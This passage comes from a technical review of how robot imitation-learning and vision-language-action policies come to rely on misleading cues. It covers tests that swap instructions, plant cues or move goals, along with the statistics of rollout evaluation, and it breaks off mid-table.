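The points are also not independent. In 13 of the 18 trained tasks, all five seeds had the same success rate, such as 28% for putting money in a safe. If the trials were independent and the true rate was 28%, five identical results would occur less than once in 2,000 times. The seeds must have largely repeated the same trials, so the 205 points carry little more information than 41 would. Even so, a correlation of −0.77 across 41 independent tasks would have a 95% range of about −0.87 to −0.61, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

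Task difficulty is a more serious alternative explanation. The policy succeeded in 59% of trials on the trained tasks and 24% on the new ones, and an unfamiliar scene could both raise the nuisance ratio and lower success. Zhang and colleagues divide the new tasks into 13 that resemble the trained ones and 10 that don't. If the ratio depended only on whether a task was trained, new but similar, or new and dissimilar, its correlation with success could be no stronger than −0.50, given the published success rates. The observed correlation is stronger, so differences between tasks within these groups must contribute to it.

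Those differences may have the same problem. A small peg leaves more background in the picture than a drawer does, and it is also harder to handle, so the task could influence both quantities:

nuisance ratio ← task → success.

The number of demonstrations played this role in Cowling's study of held-out error. Zhang and colleagues tested only one policy, so their correlation is across tasks and doesn't show whether a policy with a lower ratio would do better on the same task. They could test that by training several policies that depend on the background to different degrees and running them all on each task.

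In another experiment, they altered the nuisance regions in 1,000 recorded episodes and checked whether the map of scores changed most where the action changed most. The correlations were between 0.64 and 0.78 for the ISS, and between 0.49 and 0.64 for maps of the network's attention weights. Attention weights show where the network gathers information, which may or may not affect the action. But the ISS is calculated from changes in the action, which accounts for part of its advantage.

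### Changing what a robot remembers

Some robot policies also receive records from earlier moments or attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether such policies use the facts in these records or merely react when someone alters them. In one task, a simulated robot had to choose, from three or five options, the colour it had been shown. Luo and colleagues repeated 388 runs from the same starting conditions with different changes to the records.

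| Change to the memory | Runs with a different outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Smallest change the number format allows | 11.9% |
| Another record with the same colour | 13.1% |
| A record with a different colour | 14.2% |

The changes that left the remembered colour intact had almost the same effect as changing it, so the first and last rows alone are not enough to show that the policy uses the colour. Averaged over the two versions of the task, a record with a different colour changed the outcome in only 1.0 percentage point more runs than another record with the same colour (90% interval −2.3 to 4.4). Changes that kept the colour may have affected the outcome because even a tiny change can grow in closed loop until it turns a near miss into a success. The routine for installing altered records may also have contributed, since the exact repeats did not go through it.

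These results don't show that the policy is unable to use its memory. The robot saw the colour again before the second attempt, so it didn't need to remember it. Its success rates were also close to chance, at 34.0% with three colours and 23.5% with five. In 17 to 30% of runs, there was at least one decision where the policy retrieved no intact replacement record.

The overall success rate can change by much less than the fraction of outcomes that change. If b successes become failures and c failures become successes in n runs, the success rate falls by (b − c)/n, but (b + c)/n of the outcomes change. With three colours, a different-colour record changed 31 of 193 outcomes. The published rates imply that 19 successes became failures and 12 failures became successes, so the success rate fell by 3.6 percentage points.

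Even a higher success rate doesn't prove that a policy uses remembered facts. In a simulated shell game with the camera blacked out, access to memory raised success from 69.5% to 73.5%. But a run counted as a success if the robot touched the correct cup at any point, even after trying a wrong one, so the robot could succeed without remembering where the object was.

Luo and colleagues built another benchmark, ChainBench, that requires memory. A robot sees which of two drawers holds an object, goes through several other episodes, and must later choose a drawer while both are closed. Without memory, it chose correctly in 53.0% of 202 cases and completed the task in 39.1%. With memory, it always chose correctly and completed the task in 74.3%. The remaining failures came from the arm's movements.

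Luo and colleagues also altered the records in 401 cases. No choice changed when they made the smallest numerical change or substituted another record of the same fact, but all 401 changed when they substituted a record of a different fact. We would expect this pattern from a system that uses the fact. But a scripted rule made these choices, so the experiment shows that the test can detect the use of a fact, not that a learned policy uses one. They did not repeat the comparison with the arm's success as the outcome, because replaying identical instructions changed about 27% of outcomes.

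### Removing and swapping the instruction

A vision-language-action model should also respond to its instruction. Two studies tested this on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave several models a blank instruction. One of them, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on tasks with different objects, and considerably worse only on long tasks. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used strings such as "xxx" in place of the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, and the arm made almost the same movements.

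No action is correct without an instruction, so these results alone don't show a fault. A policy that normally follows instructions might reasonably fall back on the task it associates with the scene. A better test is to give a different valid instruction in the same scene. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both objects present. Success dropped almost to zero, and in the rollouts they examined, the policy tended to carry out the original task. This is much stronger evidence that the scene determines the action when the instruction should.

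The training data may make this mistake easy to learn. If each scene came with only one instruction, a policy could fit the demonstrations perfectly from either one alone. The traffic log in which the light never changes has the same problem.

Rewording an instruction is a different test, because the right action stays the same. A policy that understands the instruction would pass, but so would one that ignores language. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a design in which a planner removes differences in wording before they reach the part of the system that produces actions. Such a system may respond the same way to different wordings and still follow a new instruction.

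Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CofactVLA*, use the comparison with a missing instruction to repair a policy. Their network, a modified π0.5, turns noise into an action through a series of corrections. It calculates each correction twice, once with the instruction (v) and once without it (u). The method then finds v⊥, the part of v at right angles to u, and applies

v + γ · v⊥, with γ = 2.

If u is (1, 0) and v is (1, 0.2), the result is (1, 0.6). The method triples the part of the correction that appears only with the instruction and leaves the rest unchanged. But if the instruction only makes the correction longer or shorter, v⊥ is zero and the method has no effect. A second component removes patterns from the network's internal features that vary more without the instruction than with it.

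On four real tasks with 100 trials each, the modified policy succeeded in 90.8% of trials in familiar scenes, compared with 71.0% for plain π0.5. When the objects, surroundings or wording changed, it succeeded in 75.8%, compared with 23.5% for plain π0.5. Plain π0.5 failed most at moving a tennis ball between plates, where its success fell from 100% to 0% with a checked tablecloth and paler plates. The instruction stayed the same, so this failure shows that the policy depended on the surroundings, but not that it ignored language.

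The simulated results are also less clear than the real ones. The modified policy succeeded in 69.1% of LIBERO-Plus trials. Zhang, Wu and colleagues do not list a score for plain π0.5 on this benchmark, but *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* reports one of 84.6%. Differences in training may explain the gap, but these scores provide no evidence that the repair makes π0.5 more robust in simulation.

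### Changing the scene

LIBERO-Plus also changes seven aspects of the input and measures success in closed loop. The table gives the success rates of three of the ten models Fei and colleagues tested, and the average drop across all ten, calculated from their results. The third model is a version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera.

| Change | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | Average drop, ten models |
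|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | |
| Camera position | 15.8% | 59.7% | 16.8% | 62 points |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6% | 37.2% | 43.7% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 79.4% | 76.7% | 51.4% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 70.4% | 77.1% | 72.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 79.6% | 85.8% | 68.2% | 30 points |
| Reworded instruction | 61.0% | 81.5% | 73.2% | 25 points |
| Background | 78.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 23 points |

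The two largest drops, from changing the starting pose and moving the camera, are the weakest evidence that a policy relies on nuisance features. A new starting pose requires different movements, so a policy may use exactly the right features and still fail because its demonstrations all started from nearly the same pose. Moving the camera changes how positions in the image correspond to positions in the room, and the right action depends on that relation. A new background, however, doesn't change the right action, so a policy that fails because of it is causally misaligned.

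When someone moves the target object, a policy can fail because it responds too little to the change. Zhou and colleagues found that OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was moved more than 0.2 units, while π0.5 still succeeded sometimes up to about 0.4. In the cases they illustrate, the arm reached for the object's usual position, and its gripper closed on empty air when the object was missing. The arm's path shows that the policy was following a remembered position. The success rate can't show this, because a policy that acted erratically on any unfamiliar image would also score zero.

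Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of observation into a score in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. In training, the policy saw one group of tasks only from the left and another only from the right. When they swapped the views, an ordinary policy never completed the requested task. Its "shortcut degree", which measures how much it carries out the tasks paired with that view in training, was 0.73. An unfamiliar view alone would not lead a policy to do those other tasks so often.

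Newer policies do better under the LIBERO-Plus changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success overall, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5, and 96.2% with new starting poses. New viewpoints and large rearrangements of objects remain harder for the policy.

Two policies with similar success totals can fail on different tasks. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared policies on 1,506 shared LIBERO-Plus tasks. In one comparison under camera changes, the new method alone succeeded on 31 tasks and the baseline alone on 28. Each policy had one rollout per task, so many of these differences may be due to chance. More rollouts also make the success rates more precise. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used 200 episodes for each combination of LIBERO-PRO task set and change, which leaves a rate near 50% uncertain by about 7 percentage points.

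### When influence does harm

Tests that record only the immediate action show that an input affects it, but not how much damage the effect does when the policy acts. Consider again the policies that copy the previous action at a share q of steps and otherwise follow the light. If we reverse the previous action by hand and hold the light fixed, the output changes in a share q of cases. The test therefore measures the influence exactly. The earlier formula for the share of wrong steps in a long run generalises to

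e = cq / (1 − q(1 − 2c)),

where c is the chance that the light changes at each step.

With q = 0.9, the input test gives the same result whether the light changes in 5% of steps or in 0.1%, but the policy is wrong at 24% of steps in the first case and only 0.9% in the second. The error rate is also not proportional to the influence. When the light changes in 5% of steps, reducing q from 0.9 to 0.2 cuts the influence by a factor of 4.5 but the error rate by a factor of about 19, because a copied mistake is much less likely to be copied again.

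A policy that responds to the colour of a wall has a different risk. Its actions don't change the colour, so there is no feedback, and even a strong influence of colour on its actions is harmless until the colour changes. Whether an influence matters depends on how the feature changes during deployment and whether the policy's actions change it. Even a policy with low sensitivity on recorded inputs can be fragile in closed loop.

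## Experiments that plant a misleading cue

Researchers testing a finished policy usually have to guess which irrelevant features it relies on. They can avoid this by planting a misleading feature in the training data. If they train a second policy without the feature and change nothing else, they know what caused any difference between the two. They can also check whether a proposed repair removes a fault whose cause they already know.

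### Adding the previous action

In de Haan and colleagues' brake lamp example, covering the dashboard removes the misleading cue, and an otherwise identical network then learns to brake for pedestrians. Their experiments make the same comparison in five simulated tasks: MountainCar, the hopping robot Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown.

For each task, one policy received the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input during training, and a control policy did not. In MountainCar and Hopper, the control received random noise in place of the previous action, so both networks had inputs of the same size. In the Atari games, the first policy received screen images with a number showing the previous action, and the control received the ordinary images.

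All the policies predicted held-out actions almost perfectly. As the number of demonstrations grew, the control policies approached the demonstrator's score. The policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the extra input had the lower held-out loss but also the lower score. Since the networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same, the extra input must have caused the worse performance.

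Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning did well on common benchmarks. They also got reasonable results when they repeated some earlier experiments with stronger optimisation and different networks. But they share only two tasks with de Haan and colleagues, MountainCar and Hopper. For Hopper, they list a score only without the previous action (3,258, against the demonstrator's 3,554), which is the setup de Haan and colleagues used as their control. The two papers' results for the planted input therefore conflict only on MountainCar.

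Spencer and colleagues tested seven tasks with and without the previous action. The extra input lowered the average score in four, raised it in two and left it unchanged in one. None of the drops was larger than the standard deviation of the scores with the extra input. In these tasks the policy receives positions and speeds directly as numbers, so a well-trained network has little to gain from the previous action. An Atari policy has to work out positions and speeds from two images, while the planted number is easy to read. Spencer and colleagues' results don't show whether better training would remove the harm in Atari too.

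### Searching for the right inputs

De Haan and colleagues tried to repair these policies with their search over masks that hide some of the inputs. For the Atari games, they first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Even 30 numbers give about a billion masks, far too many to try one by one, so the search learns a weight for each feature instead:

1. Draw a mask at random, showing features with high weights more often. At first all masks are equally likely.
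2. Let the policy act with this mask for one run, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from which features were visible. Its coefficients are the new weights.
4. Repeat, and finally keep the features with positive weights.

Over 100 steps, the network that misreads the traffic light 10% of the time chooses correctly at 90% of steps if it receives only the light, and at 50% if it receives neither the light nor the previous action. If it receives the previous action, with or without the light, it copies that action and scores about 55%. Averaged over the masks, including the light adds 20 points and including the previous action subtracts 15, so the search keeps the light and hides the previous action. The regression assumes that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which isn't quite true here but is close enough to find the best mask.

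In MountainCar and Hopper, the search found the true causes within tens of runs and recovered most of the lost reward. GAIL, a method that adjusts a policy until its own runs resemble the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the search matched a control policy that used the same compressed images, and in Enduro it recovered part of the loss. De Haan and colleagues also randomised the numbers that the search had rejected in Pong and reconstructed the screen. The ball and paddles stayed the same, but the planted number changed.

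When the search used the demonstrator's labels instead of rewards, it needed far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. Searching with labels did not work for the Atari games, probably because agreement with the demonstrator is an imperfect substitute for the game's score.

To test whether separate features were needed, de Haan and colleagues mixed the MountainCar inputs so that each number could contain some of the previous action. The final score fell from −137 to −145 when the search used rewards, and from −140 to −165 when it used labels.

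Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, argue that separate features are unnecessary, and add the search to the action-chunking policy ACT. In their simulated task, one robot arm picks up a red cube and hands it to another. Six other cubes appeared in every training demonstration, always with the same colours and positions. Chen and colleagues then removed them. The table shows how often each policy completed each stage, averaged over three training runs with 50 trials each.

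| Policy | Six cubes in the test | Touched the red cube | Lifted it | Handed it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | Yes | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| ACT | No | 87% | 54% | 23% |
| With the search | No | 88% | 84% | 82% |
| With a random mask | No | 91% | 82% | 48% |

The text of the paper gives 88% for the search's final success, but both of its tables give 82%.

The cubes never changed during ACT's training, so they can't have been correlated with anything the demonstrator did, although Chen and colleagues attribute ACT's failure to a false correlation between the cubes and the task. None of the demonstrations showed what to do without the cubes. A policy can therefore depend on an irrelevant feature even if the data contain no misleading correlation.

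The results are also weaker evidence for the causal search than the jump from 23% to 82% suggests. A random mask raised success to 48%, so training under many masks accounts for much of the gain. The image representation has 153,600 features, and each trial run gives the regression only one number, so the search can't reliably determine which features are causes and may just find a mask that works. The search also uses rewards from trial runs, which ordinary ACT never receives.

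Varying the cubes in the demonstrations was even more effective. ACT trained with one to six extra cubes, in different colours and positions, succeeded in 91% of trials with no extra cubes, although no demonstration had an empty background. When every demonstration had six extra cubes, again in varying colours and positions, it succeeded in only 34%. This fix requires new demonstrations, and someone has to know what to vary.

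### Cues that a policy also needs

Engineers often can't hide a misleading input because the policy needs it for something else. A single camera image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving, so a driving policy needs earlier images, but those also reveal its previous action. Wen and colleagues note that in several studies, policies drove best when given just one image.

In Wen and colleagues' six tasks, the clones' actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's. Clones with a larger gap in predictability tended to earn a smaller share of the demonstrator's reward. This fits the copying explanation, but with only six tasks, differences in task difficulty could also contribute.

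Their repair trains a second network, called an adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. The policy learns to predict the next action while making the previous one as hard as possible for the adversary to recover. But removing every trace of the previous action would do harm, because the traffic light's colour alone predicts that action 95% of the time, and the policy would have to discard the colour as well.

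Wen and colleagues avoid this by also giving the adversary the correct next action as input. At the light, that action already reveals the colour. Features that contain only the colour therefore add nothing, and the adversary still predicts the previous action correctly 95% of the time. Features that contain the previous action raise this to 100%, so training discourages them. The method needs only the recorded demonstrations, and they report significant improvements. But Spencer and colleagues note that a version without the adversary did about as well as DAgger in many of the same experiments, so the network's design may explain part of the gain.

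A car's own speed is another input that a policy needs but can misuse. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, describe policies that stop too often and have trouble starting again, which they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that has stopped usually stays stopped for many more frames, so low speed strongly predicts no acceleration. Without the speed input, the policy can't tell when to brake or accelerate to reach a target speed, so Codevilla and colleagues kept the input and also trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the speed. This encourages that part to use visible evidence, such as free road or the state of a traffic light.

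*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) counts these failures directly, classifying a failed simulated drive as inertia if the car stood still for the last eight seconds before the time limit. A training loss for predicting when to stop and go greatly reduced the problem, though a few cars still got stuck at traffic lights. The paper also suggests that moving traffic can free a stuck car, because the changed scene makes the policy output a different action.

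Standing still for eight seconds doesn't show what caused the failure. A policy that ignores its speed but can't recognise a green light would also stand still that long. A researcher could test whether the speed input is the cause by keeping the image fixed, setting the speed to that of a moving car, and checking whether the policy accelerates.

### New destinations for the same recording

Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a driving benchmark in which past motion no longer predicts where the car should go. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset and kept the first second of each. They then searched the connected lanes for alternative destinations, about as far away as the original, that the car could reach by going straight, turning or changing lanes. This gave about 9,100 combinations of scene and destination.

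The planner MTR predicts six possible paths from a map and the past motion of all the cars. In closed-loop tests, with simulated traffic that reacted to the car, it reached the original destination in 51% of scenes, but in only 21% of scenes in the larger set.

That drop isn't evidence of copying, because MTR doesn't receive the destination as an input. Without that input, even a planner with a perfect model of the road would have no basis for driving to a new destination. The larger set also appears to include the original destinations. If MTR still reached those 51% of the time, those successes alone would give it a success rate of about 22% on the larger set.

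Zhou, Shi and Li recognised that the comparison was unfair and reran MTR, this time always following the predicted path that ended nearest the destination. Success rose to 31%. The remaining failures may include scenes where none of the six paths led to the right place. A version with added reinforcement learning, which did receive the destination, succeeded in 50% of cases. It almost never got stuck, but it left the road more often than MTR (27% against 9%) and collided more often (22% against 16%).

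To test for copying, researchers would need to give the planner the destination during training. They could then change only the destination, keeping the recorded motion fixed, and see whether the planned path changes to match.

### The gripper as evidence of where the object is

*Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) studies a cue that is reliable in demonstrations but not when the policy acts. A human demonstrator steers the gripper towards the object, so the gripper's position indicates where the object is. A policy also needs this input to determine how far it still has to move. Malili trained policies on two simulated tasks, fitting a nut over a peg and moving a can, with 200 human demonstrations of each. Random noise made the recorded object positions less reliable, which favoured relying on the gripper's position instead.

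Suppose the noisy reading of the object's position has error variance s². An estimate from the gripper's position, which Malili calls the anchor, has an independent error with variance V. If a policy gives weight α to the reading and 1 − α to the anchor, its estimate has error variance

α²s² + (1 − α)²V.

This is smallest when

α = V/(V + s²).

A linear model of the nut task puts the anchor's typical error, √V, at about 30 mm. With noise of 12 mm, the formula then gives

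α = 30²/(30² + 12²) = 900/1,044 = 0.86.

To measure α, Malili shifted the object's position in the policy's input by 5 mm in each direction and recorded how much the action changed. α is this change divided by the corresponding change for a policy trained without noise. The diffusion policies had an α of only 0.23. Solving the formula for V gives a typical anchor error of about 6.5 mm:

6.5²/(6.5² + 12²) = 42/186 = 0.23.

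The policies therefore relied on the gripper much more than the linear model predicted. A flexible network can fit the link between gripper and object in the training demonstrations more closely than a linear model can. In line with this, a simpler network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), relied more on the gripper when it had less data, with α falling from 0.60 with 200 demonstrations to 0.36 with 50.

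Malili calculated V from the α measured at 12 mm, so the formula has to agree with the measurement there. To test the formula, Malili kept V fixed and predicted α at other noise levels before training the policies. Across ten predictions, covering both tasks and both kinds of network, the average error was 0.025, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. The table gives the results for diffusion policies on the can task.

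| Noise in training | Predicted α | Measured α | Success with perfect readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 (by definition) | 100% |
| 6 mm | 0.542 | 0.527 | 88% |
| 9 mm | 0.359 | 0.354 | 76% |
| 12 mm | Used to calculate V | 0.25 | 65% |
| 18 mm | 0.133 | 0.137 | 38% |
| 24 mm | 0.082 | 0.087 | 22% |

A low α could also mean that the policy overestimates the noise and assumes the object is near its average position. Malili tested this with perfect readings. If the can is 100 mm from its average position and α is 0.25, such a policy would act as if the can were only 25 mm away from it. The diffusion policies' estimates would be off by less than 1 mm, which rules out this explanation but doesn't prove that the policies combine the two sources exactly as the formula assumes.

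### When the policy moves the gripper

Bad readings can still mislead a policy with a low α. If every reading is off by 10 mm and α is 0.25, the policy's estimate at a single decision moves by only 2.5 mm. But the gripper then moves towards that estimate, and the policy treats the new position as independent evidence, even though its own action produced it. Swamy and colleagues' cloned policy made the same mistake when it kept pressing the wrong button. In a simplified case where the gripper reaches each estimate before the next decision, the error grows to 4.4 mm at the second decision and 9.4 mm by the tenth.

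Until the gripper touches the object, a policy that starts from the usual position gets the same inputs whether the readings have a constant error or the object is actually in a different place. A policy that tracks real objects well must therefore also follow the false readings.

Malili ran the policies with a constant 10 mm offset and measured how far this shifted the point where the gripper closed. Of the 24 policies trained with noise, 15 passed checks Malili had set in advance for competence and for an α low enough to make the test informative. In all 15, that point shifted by a fraction of the offset larger than α, so the protection was reduced or lost, although for one policy the uncertainty range extended down to α.

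Malili preregistered the prediction that every policy would follow the offset fully. Only eight met the criterion for this, and the other seven followed it partly, so the registered verdict was mixed. Three of those seven were MLPs. When Malili moved the real object instead, the MLPs followed it only 60 to 81% of the way, so their weak response to the offset reflects poor tracking rather than protection. Malili did not run this check on the other four, which were diffusion policies and may have kept some protection.

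Poor tracking could also explain why diffusion policies with a low α succeeded less often even with perfect readings. In the simplified case above, a policy with an α of 0.087 would cover in ten decisions only about 60% of the distance to the object's true position.

Malili tested whether α predicts success on new policies trained with 9 and 18 mm of noise. The measured α predicted success rates of 76.0% and 40.2%, and the policies succeeded in 75.8% and 37.5% of 120 trials each. But the noise level alone predicted success equally well, at 74.7% and 39.7%. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a low α causes the failures or whether noisy training harms the policies in some other way. One could separate these explanations by comparing policies with the same training noise but different α, such as policies trained on different numbers of demonstrations. For the MLPs, α and success were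 only weakly related.

Among the other registered tests, the linear model's predictions failed, and two further closed-loop predictions, about large offsets and rapidly changing noise, had mixed results. Publishing these results makes the successful predictions more credible because it shows that Malili did not report only the tests that worked.

The evidence comes from one author and two simulated tasks, with two training runs per setting. The noise was artificial, and the policies received object positions as numbers instead of camera images. Errors in a real vision system depend on the viewpoint and what blocks the camera, and the formula may not hold for them.

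### Moving the coin

A misleading cue can also affect a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which has no demonstrator to copy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach.

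In many of the new levels, the agent avoided the obstacles, ran past the coin and reached the end. An agent that couldn't cope with unfamiliar levels would have hit an enemy or got stuck. This agent had the skills to get the coin, so it failed because it had the wrong target, not because it lacked ability. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. It is also causal misalignment as this report uses the term, because the agent's actions depend on the layout of the level when they should depend on the coin.

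The success rate alone would be a misleading measure of whether the agent learned the intended task, because the agent often collects the coin on its way to the end. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the small difference may arise because the trained agent avoids hazards better, and observes that it ran right past the coin without seeking it.

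The 2021 experiment used an invisible coin to estimate how often an agent would miss the coin if it ignored the coin entirely. The trained agent missed the visible coin less often than this, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training. The coin therefore seems to have influenced the agent's actions somewhat, though often not enough for the agent to collect it.

Running the agent in any number of levels of the original kind would not have revealed the fault. A car that copies its previous action eventually breaks the misleading correlation by its own driving. A CoinRun agent can't move the coin, so someone else has to separate it from the end of the level.

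Varying the coin's position during training reduces the problem. In the 2021 experiment, agents missed the coin less often when more of their training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that even limited variation can be enough to prevent it. When the coin appeared anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in a level.

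Moving the coin shows that the agent isn't mainly pursuing the coin, but it doesn't show what the agent pursues instead. In training, the agent could reach the reward by heading for the end of the level, heading for the wall there, or running right. All three still lead to the same place when only the coin moves. To find out which one guides the agent, researchers would have to separate them too, for example by putting a similar wall in the middle of a level.

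## Trials in which the policy acts

Moving the coin revealed a fault because the agent then had to play the new levels itself. A rollout is the most direct measure of execution error because the policy's own actions produce the states it must handle. If each run ends in success or failure, the execution error is the demonstrator's success rate minus the policy's, so both need trials under the same conditions.

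In *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), four policies moved objects between two bins with a robot arm, and a person controlling the same arm did the same task in 396 further runs. With failures counted as lost time, the best policy took about seven times as long per object as the person. The arm can't be the cause of that gap, because the person used it too.

However, a success rate does not show why a policy fails. A rate of 60% could result from reliance on the wrong features, a hidden confounder or compounding error, and an estimate from ten rollouts is also very imprecise.

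### How many rollouts

For k successes in n rollouts, write p for k/n and z for 1.96. The 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

If a policy succeeds in six of ten trials, the interval for its true success rate runs from 31% to 83%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the intervals for every possible result of ten trials, and even for ten successes the interval extends down to 72%. Narrowing the uncertainty to 10 percentage points either way takes about 100 rollouts, and halving that margin takes about 400 in total.

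Comparing two policies takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% level, each policy needs about

n = [1.96 · √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

rollouts, where m is the average of the two rates. For 60% and 70%, n is 356. Arkhangelskiy surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that 10 to 20 rollouts per condition was most common. None of the 13 gave confidence intervals.

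Repeating rollouts with the same objects or the same trained network reduces uncertainty only about those objects or that network. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that support for a claim about unfamiliar objects depends on how many objects are tested, however often the robot tries each one. A thousand rollouts of one trained network don't show how much a second training run would differ. In Cowling's experiments, changing only the random seed greatly changed how often SmolVLA moved the arm.

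### Same starts, hidden labels

In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) ran each of two shirt-folding policies five times from each of five starting arrangements. The policies succeeded in 72% and 80% of runs, but the starting arrangement mattered far more than the policy. The first policy succeeded in all ten runs from two of the arrangements and in three of ten from two others. If each policy had been tested from a different set of arrangements, either could have scored higher.

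Running both policies from every start removes this problem and can also save rollouts. Only the starts where one policy succeeds and the other fails help tell the policies apart. If two policies with success rates of 60% and 70% disagree on 20% of starts, about 155 pairs are enough to distinguish them. If their results are independent, they disagree on 46% of starts, and pairing saves no rollouts.

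Repeating the same starts can also expose a change in the surroundings. After someone reorganised the laboratory, Kress-Gazit and colleagues reran the first policy from four of the old starting arrangements. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 earlier runs from those arrangements, but it failed in all eight runs after the reorganisation. If the reorganisation had made no difference, the 15 failures among the 28 runs would include all eight later runs by chance only about once in 500 times. The result doesn't show which change in the room was responsible.

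The person who scores the runs can introduce bias too. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe how three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two called it a failure and one a success. They therefore recommend writing down detailed success criteria in advance and hiding from the evaluator which policy is running. In *Mulligan* (2026), the policies run under anonymous labels that change at every start, so an evaluator can't learn to recognise a policy by its label. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) also randomises the order of the policies at each start, which spreads slow changes in lighting, wear and the operator's attention over all of them.

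### Stopping early

Checking the results as they arrive and stopping once the difference looks significant makes false alarms more likely. With five evenly spaced checks, each at the 5% level, two equally good policies will appear to differ about 14% of the time.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called STEP that lets researchers check the results after every trial. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials and an overall false-alarm rate, which STEP divides equally among the checks. With a maximum of 50 trials and a rate of 5%, each check may add 0.1 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. STEP calculates in advance which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each check.

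Two versions of a towel-folding policy, saved at different points in the same training run, succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 rollouts each. With STEP, the comparison would have ended after 19 to 23 rollouts of each version, depending on the maximum number of rollouts allowed. The better version's error on held-out actions was only 16% lower. Each version ran ten times from each of the same five starts, so the result applies only to those starts.

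Comparing policies with similar success rates still takes many trials. One vision-language-action model put a carrot on a plate in 68 of 100 trials and another did so in 76 of 100, but the results were inconclusive under STEP and the two other sequential tests. Snyder and colleagues estimate that resolving a difference of this size would take up to about 500 trials.

Measuring a more informative outcome than success or failure can also reduce the number of trials needed. Arkhangelskiy compares how long two policies take to place each object, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions of completion times. This method detected a difference within two pairs of policies, with 25 and 30 rollouts per object, but did not distinguish the closest pair. A significant gap shows that the times differ, but not which policy is better, because one may be faster when nothing goes wrong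 while the other fails less often.

### Comparisons across many sites

A single laboratory can test only a few scenes, so *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread its trials over seven universities. For each comparison, a central server picked two of seven policies at random. The evaluator, who didn't know which policies they were, chose the scene and task, and both policies attempted it from closely matched starting conditions. The evaluator then gave each a progress score from 0 to 100 and said which was better.

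The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking gives each policy a strength θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A)).

Atreya and colleagues extended this model to account for task difficulty, because a task that is trivial or impossible for both policies reveals little about which is stronger. After 612 comparisons, their ranking agreed with a reference ranking better than one from a conventional test on 17 fixed tasks did. But the reference ranking came from running all seven policies on the tasks that evaluators had chosen for the paired comparisons, and 1,224 of its 4,284 rollouts came from those comparisons. This overlap favours the new method.

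Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, made 5,699 such comparisons at 124 sites, with several kinds of robot. They also trained the policies further on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 tasks and ranked them again. Agreement between the rankings for different robots was only 0.24, where 1 means identical rankings, so even a precise ranking on one robot is weak evidence of how the policies would rank on another.

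### Where in the task a run fails

Success rates can't distinguish between policies when none of them finishes a task. No policy finished any of Nguyen and colleagues' five humanoid robot tasks, but average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) divides eight simulated two-armed tasks into stages and records which stages each run completes. Three policies never lifted a tray, but they got 35% to 48% of the way through the task.

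Kress-Gazit and colleagues scored a pancake task in this way. For each stage, the table gives the share of runs that passed among those that had passed the stage before. These shares are calculated from the researchers' counts, assuming every run went through the stages in order.

| Policy | Flipped the pancake | Then picked it up | Then finished | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
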